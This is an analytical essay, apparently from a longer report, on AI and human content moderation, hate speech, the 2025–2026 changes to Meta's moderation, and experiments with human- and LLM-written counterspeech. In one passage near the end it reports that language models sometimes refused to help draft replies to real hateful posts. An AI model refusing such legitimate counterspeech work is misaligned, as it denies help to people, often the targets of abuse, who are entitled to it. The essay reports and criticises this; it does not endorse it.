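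In some of these cases the rule itself was the problem, and even a perfectly accurate classifier would only have enforced it more consistently. Meta long treated "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", as praise whenever someone applied it to a person on its list of dangerous individuals. The Oversight Board reported in 2024 that the word had led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms, although Arabic speakers also use it neutrally for people who die violently.

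English-language rules have produced similar results. Common Sense Media's *When Racial Violence Goes Viral* describes leaked Facebook training documents that treated "White men" as a protected category but not "Black children". Facebook's rules covered race and sex but not age, so a group defined by both race and age was not protected. To tell a bad rule from a bad classifier, an outsider needs to know which rule the platform applied to each post and whether a program, a user or an employee first flagged it.

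### Language models replace Meta's reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors for moderation and more on advanced AI systems, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. The company aims to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026).

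Meta says the models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more actual violations. Older classifiers often react to single words. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the new models are supposed to grasp nuance better and cover more languages. A model that understood a whole post might recognize that Marta was quoting the foreman.

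Several Meta employees, however, told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't, according to Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. One said that even users who know someone at Meta struggle to reach a person who can help. Layoffs had cut some teams by half or two-thirds, according to the Guardian's report, which Heer (2026) quotes in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. These employees see cases that outsiders don't, but they see more of the mistakes than the correct decisions, and they have watched colleagues lose their jobs to these systems.

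Meta and its employees could both be right. In an invented example, human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 on posts in widely used languages and 100 on posts in a less common one. If the models make 20% fewer mistakes in the widely used languages (720) and 50% more in the less common one (150), the total falls by 13%, to 870, although speakers of the less common language are worse off. Meta's statement gives only an average, so it doesn't rule out this pattern.

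The claim also depends on what Meta counts as a mistake. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the company trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Appeals are a sensible source because a second person has looked at the post. But if those reviewers tended to uphold the removal of posts about racism, a model that copied them would seem accurate in any test that treated their decisions as correct. This is a reasonable worry given Lee and colleagues' finding about human users.

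Appeals are the main way for users to correct moderation errors, so they matter more as automation spreads. Meta says people can appeal decisions they think are wrong, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. A second model can catch a random error by the first, but it is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding that both models learned from the same data.

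Meta has admitted some errors, mostly in cases that drew wide attention. On October 17, 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Wallace reports that a Meta vice president first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said security systems had detected someone using a tool based on Claude to read profiles and posts. Under either explanation, Instagram suspended the account for its activity rather than for what it said. A researcher who knew only that a protest group had disappeared during a protest would probably have assumed it was suspended for its speech.

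In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his reach before the October runoff. The campaign of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula is hardly a marginalized speaker, but the case is useful because a court could demand answers that ordinary users never get. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors, while the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced more restrictions than Bolsonaro's. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's explanation. An accidental technical fault can still affect mostly one side, as BSR had found with Arabic, so the court would need the restriction records for both candidates to tell how unequal the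 treatment was.

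## Evidence that moderation helps targeted people speak

A platform that wrongly deletes Marta's post about the slur can also delete the threats strangers send her for writing it. Defenders of moderation say deleting the threats lets people like her keep speaking. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) similarly justifies the company's rules by saying that people feel comfortable expressing themselves only if Meta also protects their safety and dignity.

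The argument has three steps. Abuse makes its targets post less or leave, moderation reduces the abuse, and the targets then post more than they would have without moderation. Each step could be true without the next. For example, the platform might delete the threats against Marta after she has closed her account, or she might stay but never mention racism again.

### Why targets go quiet

Much of the evidence for the first step is self-reported. *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research on religious minorities in Bangladesh, a mostly Muslim country, which found that fear of isolation led members to hide their identities, avoid sharing their experiences, or withdraw. Research that Rho cites found something similar among Black users.

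Such accounts explain why people go quiet, but they can't show how many do or what those people would otherwise have written. Research on a platform's current users also misses anyone who has left.

People may stay silent partly because of dangers outside the platform. Das and colleagues note that social media rumors about insults to the majority religion have often fueled assaults on Hindus in Bangladesh. A Hindu who fears such an attack has a reason to stay silent even if she has never received an abusive reply, and deleting abusive replies wouldn't remove that reason.

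### Experiments that hid toxic posts

Researchers can test the later steps by hiding toxic material from a random half of users and comparing how much the two halves write. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, did this without the platforms' help. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For six weeks in 2022, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from the treatment group, usually within half a second and without telling them.

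The extension used the Detoxify classifier. Raters had labeled its training comments as toxic if they were likely to make someone leave a discussion or give up on sharing their view. If the raters were right, hiding such comments should have increased participation.

On average, hiding content with the extension didn't clearly lead users to react or post more on Facebook or Twitter. Their time on Facebook fell by 9%, and they spent more time on other social media sites, where the extension hid nothing. On their phones, where the extension didn't work, they wrote about 0.9 fewer tweets a day, compared with an average of 2.8.

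*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two much larger trials on Nextdoor. In the first, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. By then, many people had seen it. In the second, Perspective scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared, and Nextdoor hid those that scored 0.70 or more.

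| Experiment | Users | Toxic material seen | Amount users wrote | Toxicity of what they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 742 | Average toxicity down 73% | No clear change overall, but fewer tweets from phones | Down 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter |
| Nextdoor, 2022 | 100,000 | Views of offensive comments down 12% | No change detected | No change detected |
| Nextdoor, 2023–2024 | 100,000 | Views of offensive posts down 95%, of comments down 70% | No change detected | No change detected |

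The Nextdoor trials are less decisive than their size suggests, because there was little abuse to remove. In the 60 days after the second trial began, the average user in the control group saw about 0.09 offensive posts and 0.24 offensive comments. The filter therefore reduced what the average user saw by only about a quarter of one offensive item. The browser extension hid roughly 20 items per user per day, which may be why it changed what people wrote and the Nextdoor filter didn't.

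The trials could also have missed a moderate rise in posting. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that the trials could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.02 standard deviations. Because some users comment far more than others, that equals about 15% of the average number of comments in the first trial and nearly 40% in the second.

As a further check, Bayesian tests were run on samples of 1,000 users, and these mostly favored "no effect". But in the second trial, the same test also favored "no effect" on views of offensive comments, even though the filter had cut those views by 70%. Because the test missed an effect that large, its results are only weak evidence that other effects are absent.

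The main problem for the claim about targets is that none of these experiments analyzed targets separately. Grüning and Katsaros divided users by how often they visited, whether they posted, and whether they had seen offensive comments before. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues divided users by platform and by how toxic their feeds had been. Neither team looked at whether the hidden material attacked the user or the user's group, and most participants were probably bystanders to most of it. If 1% of users are frequent targets who post as much as anyone else, and they all double their posting, the overall average rises by only 1%.

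Bystanders may also react to abuse differently from its targets. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Yet there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one. People can engage with toxic posts and still be worse off for reading them, so the drop in time on Facebook doesn't show that hiding those posts harmed anyone.

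The extension also left insults online and hid them only on the participant's own screen. If it hid a threat from Marta, she might feel calmer, but her neighbors and employer could still read it, and the man who wrote it could still act on it.

There is better evidence that removal reduces later abuse. Grüning and Katsaros describe a Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues in which removing a comment made its author less likely to post similar ones, while hiding it had no significant effect. Facebook told users when it removed their comments but not when it hid them, and Grüning and Katsaros think this explains the difference. They also cite research linking Reddit's 2015 ban on several well-known forums to less hate speech among the users who stayed, and a German law on online hate to fewer hateful posts and hate crimes. These studies all measured attackers' behavior, so they can't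 show whether the people attacked began to speak.

In an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Americans on Bluesky, a feed that ranked toxic posts lower reduced users' exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment (Northwestern University, 2026). That should reassure companies worried about losing customers, but people can enjoy a feed without posting, so the enjoyment result doesn't show whether moderation helps them speak.

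### Meta loosens its rules

In January 2025 Meta reduced moderation for billions of people, the reverse of these experiments. It dropped several hate speech rules worldwide, so users may now call gay and transgender people mentally ill. It stopped searching for less serious violations and relied on users to report them. It also required more certainty before removing a post, and ended its fact-checking program in the United States. If moderation helps targeted people speak, they should have faced more abuse and posted less after these changes.

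*More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025) reports a survey of 7,032 users in 86 countries by three campaign groups, UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD. Of these users, 77% felt less safe expressing themselves, 21% felt the same and 2% felt safer. Among women, LGBTQ people and people of color, the share who felt less safe ranged from 77% to 83%. Just over a quarter of all respondents said someone had targeted them directly with harmful content since January.

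The groups recruited respondents through their own mailing lists and social media accounts, partly to keep trolls out. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't generalize to all Meta users. People who follow a group that is campaigning against a policy are more likely to notice and report the policy's harms. One question also mentioned "Meta's recent rollbacks" before asking how concerned people were, which may have encouraged them to express concern.

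Even a random sample would not have answered the main question, because the survey measured how safe people felt, not how much they posted. Sherman and colleagues say they found increased self-censorship, but the evidence is mostly individual testimony. GLAAD quotes one respondent who wrote, "There are times when I am afraid to comment on a post". That is a real loss, and a large one if many people feel the same way, but the survey doesn't show how many comments went unwritten.

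ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, used a classifier to find antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025) reports that these comments rose from an average of 6.5 a day before February 4, 2025, to almost 30 a day in the following two months.

But the total number of comments on these pages rose about eightfold at the same time. ADL says that the antisemitic share stayed relatively consistent, and takes this as a sign that Meta had reduced moderation of every kind. However, its figures imply that the share fell by about 40%. Weaker moderation could explain an eightfold rise only if Meta had previously blocked seven of every eight comments. It seems more likely that most of the increase came from more people arguing about politics in the weeks after Donald Trump took office.

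Meta called ADL's methodology flawed and said its old rules would also have allowed all but one of the comments ADL quoted, according to JNS, a Jewish news agency. Even so, someone who gets 30 antisemitic comments a day is worse off than someone who gets six or seven, regardless of how many other comments they receive.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, compared nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta's change. Violent threats quadrupled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The center attributes the increase to Meta's scaling back of proactive enforcement.

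This is better evidence than ADL's that abuse increased because it covers a longer period, but it still can't separate the effects of the new rules from those of the changed political climate. Members of Congress are also unusual targets because they have staff to read their comments and jobs that require them to keep speaking. Both groups counted what other people wrote to the politicians but didn't measure whether the politicians wrote less.

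Meta's own figures show much less change. They measure prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. In the first quarter after the change, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). A spokesman told AFP that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025.

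These figures could be accurate and still miss the harm. A post that calls a lesbian mentally ill no longer breaks Meta's rules, so views of it no longer count toward the figures. An average over all users can also hide a large change for a small group. Suppose 1% of users belong to a targeted group, and abuse rises from 0.1% to 0.5% of what they see. If nothing changes for other users, the overall figure rises by 0.004 percentage points, too little to show up in numbers that Meta rounds to the nearest hundredth.

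Comparisons over time are also about to get harder. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that it would use AI to help measure prevalence from its next reports onward. A later rise or fall in reported prevalence may therefore partly reflect the new method.

Meta's change provides some evidence for the second step, since its critics found more abuse where they looked, but only weak evidence for the first. Testing the third would require using Meta's records to compare how much targeted users and other users posted before and after January 2025.

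### Feedback that explains the offense

Hartmann and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers often miss hate that uses no crude words, so a platform that relies on them will leave some abuse up even under strict rules. Das and colleagues use the term "insensitive speech" for even milder remarks, which dismiss or misrepresent a minority's culture without open hostility. In Bangladesh, such remarks might concern the idols that Hindus use in worship, or the pork and frog that some Indigenous communities eat.

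Twenty-two people from Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma communities, the country's largest religious and Indigenous minorities, helped build a collection of 132 hurtful statements. They explained what was wrong with each, drawing on religious texts, oral history and their own lives. When given a new remark, Mod-Guide finds relevant explanations in the collection and adds them to a prompt for GPT-4, which writes the moderation feedback. For a joke about idols, for example, GPT-4 can use a Hindu participant's explanation of why it hurts instead of having to infer the reason.

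Das and colleagues found this feedback more accurate in context than GPT-4's answers without the collection. Fifteen people from majority and minority communities rated how useful the feedback was. Their ratings differed by ethnicity but not by religion, though with so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference between religions.

If a platform used the tool only to give feedback, a Muslim who believes that worshipping idols is wrong could still say so, and would learn how the remark sounds to a Hindu. The Facebook study also gives some reason to think that telling commenters about a problem works better than silently hiding their comments. But Das and colleagues tested only the quality of the feedback, not whether anyone rewrote a remark after reading it or whether Hindu and Chakma users felt freer to post.

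### The same powers in other hands

Free-speech critics reply that a company with the power to protect minorities can use the same power against them, and that minorities rarely decide who holds it. Meta's change is an example. AFP reported in The Star that many people saw it as an attempt to appease the new Trump administration. According to Sherman and colleagues, Meta reportedly didn't consult civil society groups beforehand. Transgender users had relied on a rule that Meta could drop in a day, and Meta could just as easily have written a rule against them.

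Some of the people whom moderation is supposed to protect make the critics' point themselves. One respondent to the campaign groups' survey said that after January, Instagram twice questioned whether the respondent was really the person posting pro-Palestinian, feminist and queer material, and threatened a suspension. The Jewish Exponent opinion piece *The Data Makes it Undeniable* accuses Facebook of removing accounts that document antisemitism while posts calling Jews "demons" get millions of views. It calls for Meta to remove more hate and fewer Jewish accounts.

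Meta's figures on wrongful removals also support the critics' case. The company estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when it was removing millions of posts a day. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta says that by the middle of this year, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct worldwide.

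Several of the audits suggest that marginalized speakers suffered more than their share of moderation mistakes. If so, they should have gained more than other users when Meta loosened its moderation and made fewer mistakes. The change could therefore test both the critics' claim and the defenders', but Meta's published totals don't show which groups got their posts back, so neither side can cite the change as evidence.

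The critics' reply is more persuasive against vague rules than specific ones. A rule against "offensive" remarks gives a company much more discretion than a rule against death threats, enough to remove Marta's complaint about her foreman. Meta's removal of the Iranian cartoon shows that a company can still remove a protester's speech under a rule against threats. But a platform could accept most of what the critics say about vague rules and still delete threats quickly.

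The studies described here show that moderation can reduce abuse, but they don't show that targeted people then speak more. Hiding toxic posts reduces how much abuse people see, and removing them with a notice can reduce how much attackers write. None of the studies measured targeted people separately, so moderation could help them speak without the results showing it.

A platform could test whether moderation helps targeted people speak by following users who have recently received a lot of abuse. It could randomly vary how quickly it reviews borderline replies to them, then track how often they post over the next few months and whether they return to the subject that drew the abuse. The experiment would cover only borderline replies because leaving threats up for a control group would be unethical.

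## Counterspeech in theory and in experiments

Critics who don't trust companies with the power to delete hate speech usually want people to answer it instead. In American law, the idea dates back at least to 1927, when Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that, where there is time for discussion, the remedy for falsehood is "more speech, not enforced silence".

Suppose a stranger comments under Marta's post about the scaffold, calling immigrants lazy parasites. A defender of counterspeech would leave the comment up and have someone reply. Replying can't remove a legitimate post by mistake, and it gives onlookers a reason to reject the insult. But this remedy assumes that the people under attack can answer, that the audience will believe them, and that an answer can undo what the insult did.

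### Who has to answer

Lepoutre (2019), in *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?*, cites the sociologist Laura Beth Nielsen for evidence that targets of hateful speech rarely respond to it. This is understandable, since a reply may provoke the attacker and the next insult will need another reply. McGowan objects that counterspeech is unfair because it "places the burden of the remedy on those targeted". Even a target who answers well has had to do extra work because someone insulted her.

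*Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study on online hate in which people whose identity was close to the target's were more likely to see counterspeech as feasible and to take part. This differs slightly from Nielsen's account but doesn't contradict it. Most targets may stay quiet while the few people who reply come disproportionately from the groups under attack, which would make the burden even more uneven.

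Targets who do speak may not get a fair hearing. A foreman who hears Marta's warnings as excuses will probably hear her rebuttal as another excuse. Hateful speech that spreads the belief that immigrants are dishonest also damages the credibility they need to answer it, and in the worst case it silences them in the illocutionary sense.

These objections count against relying on the target to reply, but much less against a reply from Marta's coworkers or a public body.

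### Trying to unring a bell

McGowan also objects that correcting a sexist remark, whoever does it, is like trying to "unring a bell". Her argument builds on the philosopher David Lewis, who compared a conversation to a game with a score. The score is what the participants currently take for granted, and it determines what they can appropriately say next. A new remark changes the score unless someone objects.

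In McGowan's example, a man at a factory uses a crude insult for the woman he slept with last night, and his coworker smiles and asks whether she has a sister. Without needing any special authority, the two men have made it acceptable, for the moment, to degrade women in that part of the factory.

Simpson (2013), in *Un-ringing the Bell*, points out that if anyone can change the conversational score with a casual remark, anyone should be able to change it back. McGowan answers that the score is easier to change in one direction than the other. Lewis had noticed something similar. Once someone objects that Australia isn't really flat the way polished steel is, it's hard to go back to calling it flat.

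Simpson explains the asymmetry through salience, meaning how prominent an idea is in people's minds. A remark can bring an idea to mind instantly, but no remark can make people stop thinking about it. Simpson imagines a blogger who falsely reports that a pop singer is transgender. Everyone soon learns that the report was wrong, yet each correction repeats the association. In the same way, saying "Immigrants are not lazy parasites" keeps people discussing whether they are.

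The evidence for this asymmetry is incomplete. Simpson cites experiments in which a single slur or an allusion to a stereotype made people judge members of the targeted group more harshly. These show how easily someone can activate a prejudice, but Simpson knew of no study that compared this with how hard it is to deactivate one. Lepoutre cites research by Adam Berinsky on the rumor that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels". Corrections made people somewhat more likely to reject the rumor, but most of the effect disappeared within weeks. A correction that fades is still better than one that backfires, and findings about a policy rumor may not apply to slurs.

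Simpson and McGowan also disagree about harm that someone quickly reverses. McGowan imagines a "whites only" sign that anyone may take down, and says it is oppressive while it is up. Simpson replies that oppression is stable and lasting, so a sign that soon comes down is too brief to count. Simpson's point is a good one about a whole society, but taking the sign down doesn't undo the loss to a customer who has already read it and left.

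### Challenging what a remark takes for granted

Langton has proposed a type of reply, called blocking, that challenges what a speaker takes for granted. The remark "Even a woman could win," for example, implies that women are weak candidates, and if nobody objects, that assumption becomes part of the conversation. Answering "No, she couldn't" disputes only the prediction, but asking "What do you mean, *even* a woman?" blocks the assumption, because the speaker then has to defend it or drop it. Blocking matters because toxic speech can work implicitly, as *The Philosophy of Counter Language* (Caponetto and Cepollaro, 2023) emphasizes.

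A hearer can also block a speaker's claim to authority. In Lepoutre's example, a colleague says, "A double espresso; make it quick!" and you answer that you don't take orders from him. He needed you to accept his authority in order to give you an order, and you didn't, so he has at most made an unsuccessful request. Langton uses Hart's empowering rules to draw a general distinction between counterspeech that contradicts harmful speech and counterspeech that undermines the power that makes the speech harmful.

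Langton goes further and claims that blocking can change what an earlier remark counts as. A stabbing counts as a killing only if the victim later dies. Similarly, if Marta's coworker tells the stranger "You don't speak for us", the stranger's comment may never have lowered Marta's standing.

Lepoutre doubts the comparison, since the death may only reveal that the stabbing was a killing all along. But even if Langton is right, blocking affects only the illocutionary act, so it can't undo the upset the comment has already caused Marta. Blocking also works badly against a speaker whose authority is secure. For example, a new laborer can't cancel the foreman's orders by asking, "Who do you think you are?"

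Blocking also runs into Simpson's problem, because the person doing it has to say the hidden assumption out loud. Lepoutre notes that the philosopher Jason Stanley has a similar worry about coded hate, which people can't expose without drawing attention to its content. One way around this is bending, which means answering as if the speaker had meant something harmless. If a stranger asks a woman of Asian descent "Where are you really from?", she can name her home town and recommend its restaurants. She avoids repeating the assumption that she is foreign, but she leaves it unchallenged, and the stranger can ask again about her ancestors.

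*Is Safer Better?* (2024) offers some indirect support for blocking. It compared machine-written replies that attacked a hateful message as a whole with replies that attacked either its unstated implication or its hateful part. It judged the more focused replies to be better counterspeech, but only from their text, so it doesn't show that they changed anyone's behavior.

### Stating the truth without repeating the insult

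Lepoutre accepts much of the argument about salience but thinks it applies mainly to negative counterspeech, which repeats a falsehood to deny it. Positive counterspeech asserts a truth incompatible with the falsehood. Martin Luther King Jr.'s "I Have a Dream" speech described Black and white Americans sitting together as equals, rather than rejecting racist stereotypes one by one. Marta's coworker could post that her crew has found three loose clamps this month. That contradicts the claim about lazy immigrants without mentioning it, and salience now works in her favor, because readers can't easily forget the clamps either.

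Berinsky's research gives this idea some support. Corrections tended to reduce belief in the death-panel rumor when people hadn't repeated the rumor beforehand.

Sometimes no positive version exists. Almost nobody would insist that Obama was born in Hawaii except to answer the conspiracy theory that he was born in Kenya, so even the true statement brings the theory to mind. A positive reply can also come too late to prevent harm. Lepoutre responds to this second problem by treating counterspeech as an ongoing process rather than a single reply. For instance, a school lesson about the work immigrants do can reach people before they hear immigrants insulted.

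Governments can engage in counterspeech through schools, politicians who denounce hateful remarks, city monuments, and public funding for civil rights groups. Corey Brettschneider and Katharine Gelber argue that the state should take primary responsibility for answering hate. This would take some of the burden off targets, and the public is more likely to listen to a government than to Marta.

But a government's prominence also draws more attention to whatever it denies, so officials have particular reason to affirm their own view instead of denying the opposing one. State counterspeech also depends on a government that wants to help, so it offers little to the Thai student with her flyer, or to a group whose own government is attacking it. Lepoutre does not claim that counterspeech makes legal restrictions unnecessary.

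### Effects on people who post hate

Most field experiments have tested whether a reply changes the behavior of the person who posted the hate. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, studied 1,350 Twitter users who had posted a racist or xenophobic tweet between November 2020 and January 2021. They randomly assigned each user to get no reply or one of three kinds:

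- an appeal to empathy, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this"
- a warning that friends and family could see the tweet
- a humorous animal picture with a caption asking the user to stop tweeting

The replies came from human-run study accounts with neutral profiles. Users who got the empathy message were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet than users who got no reply. They also posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average over the next four weeks. The warnings and jokes had no consistent effect.

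These results are weaker after correction for testing several outcomes. The corrected p-values were 0.053 for deletion and 0.11 for later xenophobic tweets, both above the usual limit of 0.05. A joint test across outcomes did find an effect of empathy (p = 0.017).

Users in the empathy group also posted about 92 fewer tweets of any kind. If that estimate is right, they posted roughly 69 fewer other tweets for each xenophobic tweet prevented. The estimate is as uncertain as the others, but Hangartner and colleagues recommend that future studies look for "chilling" effects beyond hate speech. Defenders of counterspeech present it as the remedy that silences nobody, so they have a particular reason to check whether it makes people post less about everything.

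A larger trial by some of the same researchers found a similar effect on deletion. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) randomized replies to 2,102 xenophobic tweets from users in the United States. Some replies asked the sender to imagine the target's experience, to compare it with being attacked online themselves, or to consider how such tweets affect people. Others only expressed disapproval.

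Senders deleted 5.1% of the tweets that got no reply, 6.6% of those that got disapproval, and 8.7% of those that got one of the three perspective messages. The share of xenophobic tweets among the senders' later posts fell from 0.6% to 0.3%, but this difference was not statistically significant. A deletion might reflect embarrassment more than a change of mind. Of the 418 answers from senders, 13 were apologetic.

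### Replies written by a language model

People who write counterspeech by hand can answer only a tiny part of the hate on a large platform. A language model could answer far more of it and fit each reply to the post. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested generic and tailored replies on 2,664 X users who had posted hate in June and July 2024. Some users got a generic message prepared in advance, others got a message that Meta's Llama 3 had tailored to their post, and a control group got nothing. Messages of both kinds appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. People checked the messages and ran the accounts that sent them.

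| Reply | Users who deleted the hateful post | Average hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Generic, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Tailored, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The generic warning reduced hateful posts the most, by about one per user. Users who got a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got the generic one, after adjustment for differences between users. Tailored empathetic replies increased toxicity more than generic empathetic replies did. They also made users 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than no reply did.

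Bär and colleagues are right to say only that AI "may" backfire. Four of the 18 comparisons in their main analysis have p-values below 0.05, and none is below 0.02. If replies had no effect, about one would fall below 0.05 by chance, and a strict correction for multiple comparisons would leave none significant. Tailored replies also didn't significantly raise toxicity compared with no reply. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that tailoring helped, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

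Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognized the tailored replies as machine-written and felt deceived. That can't fully explain the result, because the generic empathy messages did almost as badly on deletions. It also can't explain why empathy worked for Hangartner and colleagues but failed here. Bär and colleagues think X may have changed, since reports described it as more hostile by then and users may have expected fewer consequences.

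Llama 3 is now several generations old, and a newer model might write better replies. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) tested replies tailored to the user's profile, the conversation and the community's norms, and the results favored tailoring. But it measured how good people thought the replies were, whereas Bär and colleagues measured what users did after getting one. People who rate a reply highly in a survey may still ignore a similar one on X.

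A reply may not need much tailoring to reduce hate. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analyzed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years, starting in 2015. Plain opinions without insults preceded the least hate, even when they contained no facts. The replies weren't randomly assigned, so people may have written calmer replies in discussions that were already calming down. If the effect is real, people who lack the time or confidence to write a careful rebuttal could still help.

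### Effects on bystanders

A reply that doesn't persuade the attacker may still influence other readers. In the trial by Gennaro and colleagues, xenophobic tweets that got no reply received an average of 1.98 likes, compared with 0.91 for tweets that got a perspective message. Deleted tweets counted as having no likes, but the extra deletions were too few to explain such a large drop unless those tweets were unusually popular. The difference in likes had a p-value of 0.04 before correction for multiple tests and 0.08 after.

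Machine-written replies may have a similar effect. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 automatic replies to tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Engagement fell by more than 20% on tweets with at least ten views. This is compatible with Bär and colleagues' findings, because the same reply could annoy a post's author and make other people less willing to share the post.

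People can engage less with hate without speaking against it more. Wang and colleagues studied whether a bot would encourage quiet people to join in counterspeech. They analyzed responses from 52 people in China, aged 18 to 27, who cared about issues such as race and gender but usually stayed out of online arguments. On a simulated forum, each person read eight hateful posts, each with a reply from Civilbot, a GPT-5 bot labeled as a platform account.

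Participants gave Civilbot 3.33 out of 5 for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. Their confidence and willingness to reply rose slightly. In interviews, some said a good reply gave them ideas for their own, while others felt they no longer needed to reply. After bad replies, one participant lost confidence because even an AI had done poorly, but another wanted to reply because Civilbot "missed the point". With so few participants and no real forum, the study can't show which reaction would be most common.

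### The missing measurement

None of these field experiments measured whether people from the attacked group felt safer after seeing a reply, posted more, or stayed on the platform longer. These outcomes matter most to the question of who gets to speak, and the moderation experiments didn't measure them either.

The experiments also shifted the burden of replying from targets to researchers. Gennaro and colleagues received 418 answers, and 180 of them repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had replied. The researchers used invented profiles, so they could treat those answers as data. If Marta sent the same replies under her own name, she might get the same answers from people who could look up where she works.

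### When AI blocks or drafts the reply

A moderation filter can prevent counterspeech even when someone is willing to write it. If Marta's coworker quotes the slur to condemn it, a classifier may flag the reply. Hartmann and colleagues found this mistake in every service they audited. One of Wang and colleagues' participants feared that strict moderation could prevent counterspeech in this way.

Blocking is especially prone to this mistake. A coded insult may pass the filter because it contains no crude words, while a reply that spells out its meaning gets a high score, so the platform would remove the reply and leave the insult up. Positive counterspeech is less likely to be blocked because it doesn't repeat the insult, but a platform that spared only positive replies would be deciding how its users may object.

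Assistants can hinder counterspeech earlier, while a person is still drafting a reply. People who want help with a reply often paste in the hateful post, which makes the request look like a request for hate. In *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024), language models sometimes refused when asked to answer real hateful posts from Reddit. As with the protest flyer, such a refusal doesn't silence a user who can write the reply unaided, but it denies help to someone who may already be upset or tired of answering.

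An assistant that helps with counterspeech can reduce the burden McGowan describes. *The role of AI in counterspeech*, a report from the German research institute bidt, says AI can help people detect hate, decide whether to respond, write the response and deal with what follows. It describes such tools as particularly useful for people who are unsure of themselves or new to counterspeech. But if only the targets of hate use these tools, they still have to do the work of responding.

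Users have mixed feelings about AI help with writing counterspeech. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) cites research in which some people thought AI would ease the emotional strain and help them express themselves. Others hesitated to use replies written entirely by AI because these lacked their voice and seemed inauthentic. Rewriting an AI draft would preserve more of the user's voice but take more of her time.

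It also matters who posts the reply. If Marta edits a draft and publishes it, the protest is hers, just as a politician's speech is her own even if an aide wrote it. If a bot replies unprompted, no member of the targeted group has protested and no coworker has taken her side. A bot that told the stranger "You don't speak for us" would be falsely claiming to belong to the group.

A bot can still have a different kind of standing. Many of Wang and colleagues' participants saw Civilbot as a representative of the community's norms, and one said that people "usually won't argue with a robot". A platform's bot may therefore work somewhat like the state in Lepoutre's account, by showing onlookers that an institution rejects the insult. But it can't show Marta what her coworkers think. If they decide that the bot's reply is enough and add nothing, she will find only an official message under the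 insult.

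## Whether an AI system's own words can silence people

Suppose the foreman responds to Marta's warning by asking a chatbot about the slipped clamp. He gets the answer "That clamp is safe" and sends the crew back up. He has set aside Marta's words in favor of the chatbot's, even though nobody deleted hers or refused to help her write them.

This section covers damage from text that an AI system supplies, rather than from text that filters and refusals withhold. The supplied text could affect users by changing how they write or how others rate them. It could also affect people who have never used the system but are described in the text.

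### Can a chatbot assert anything?

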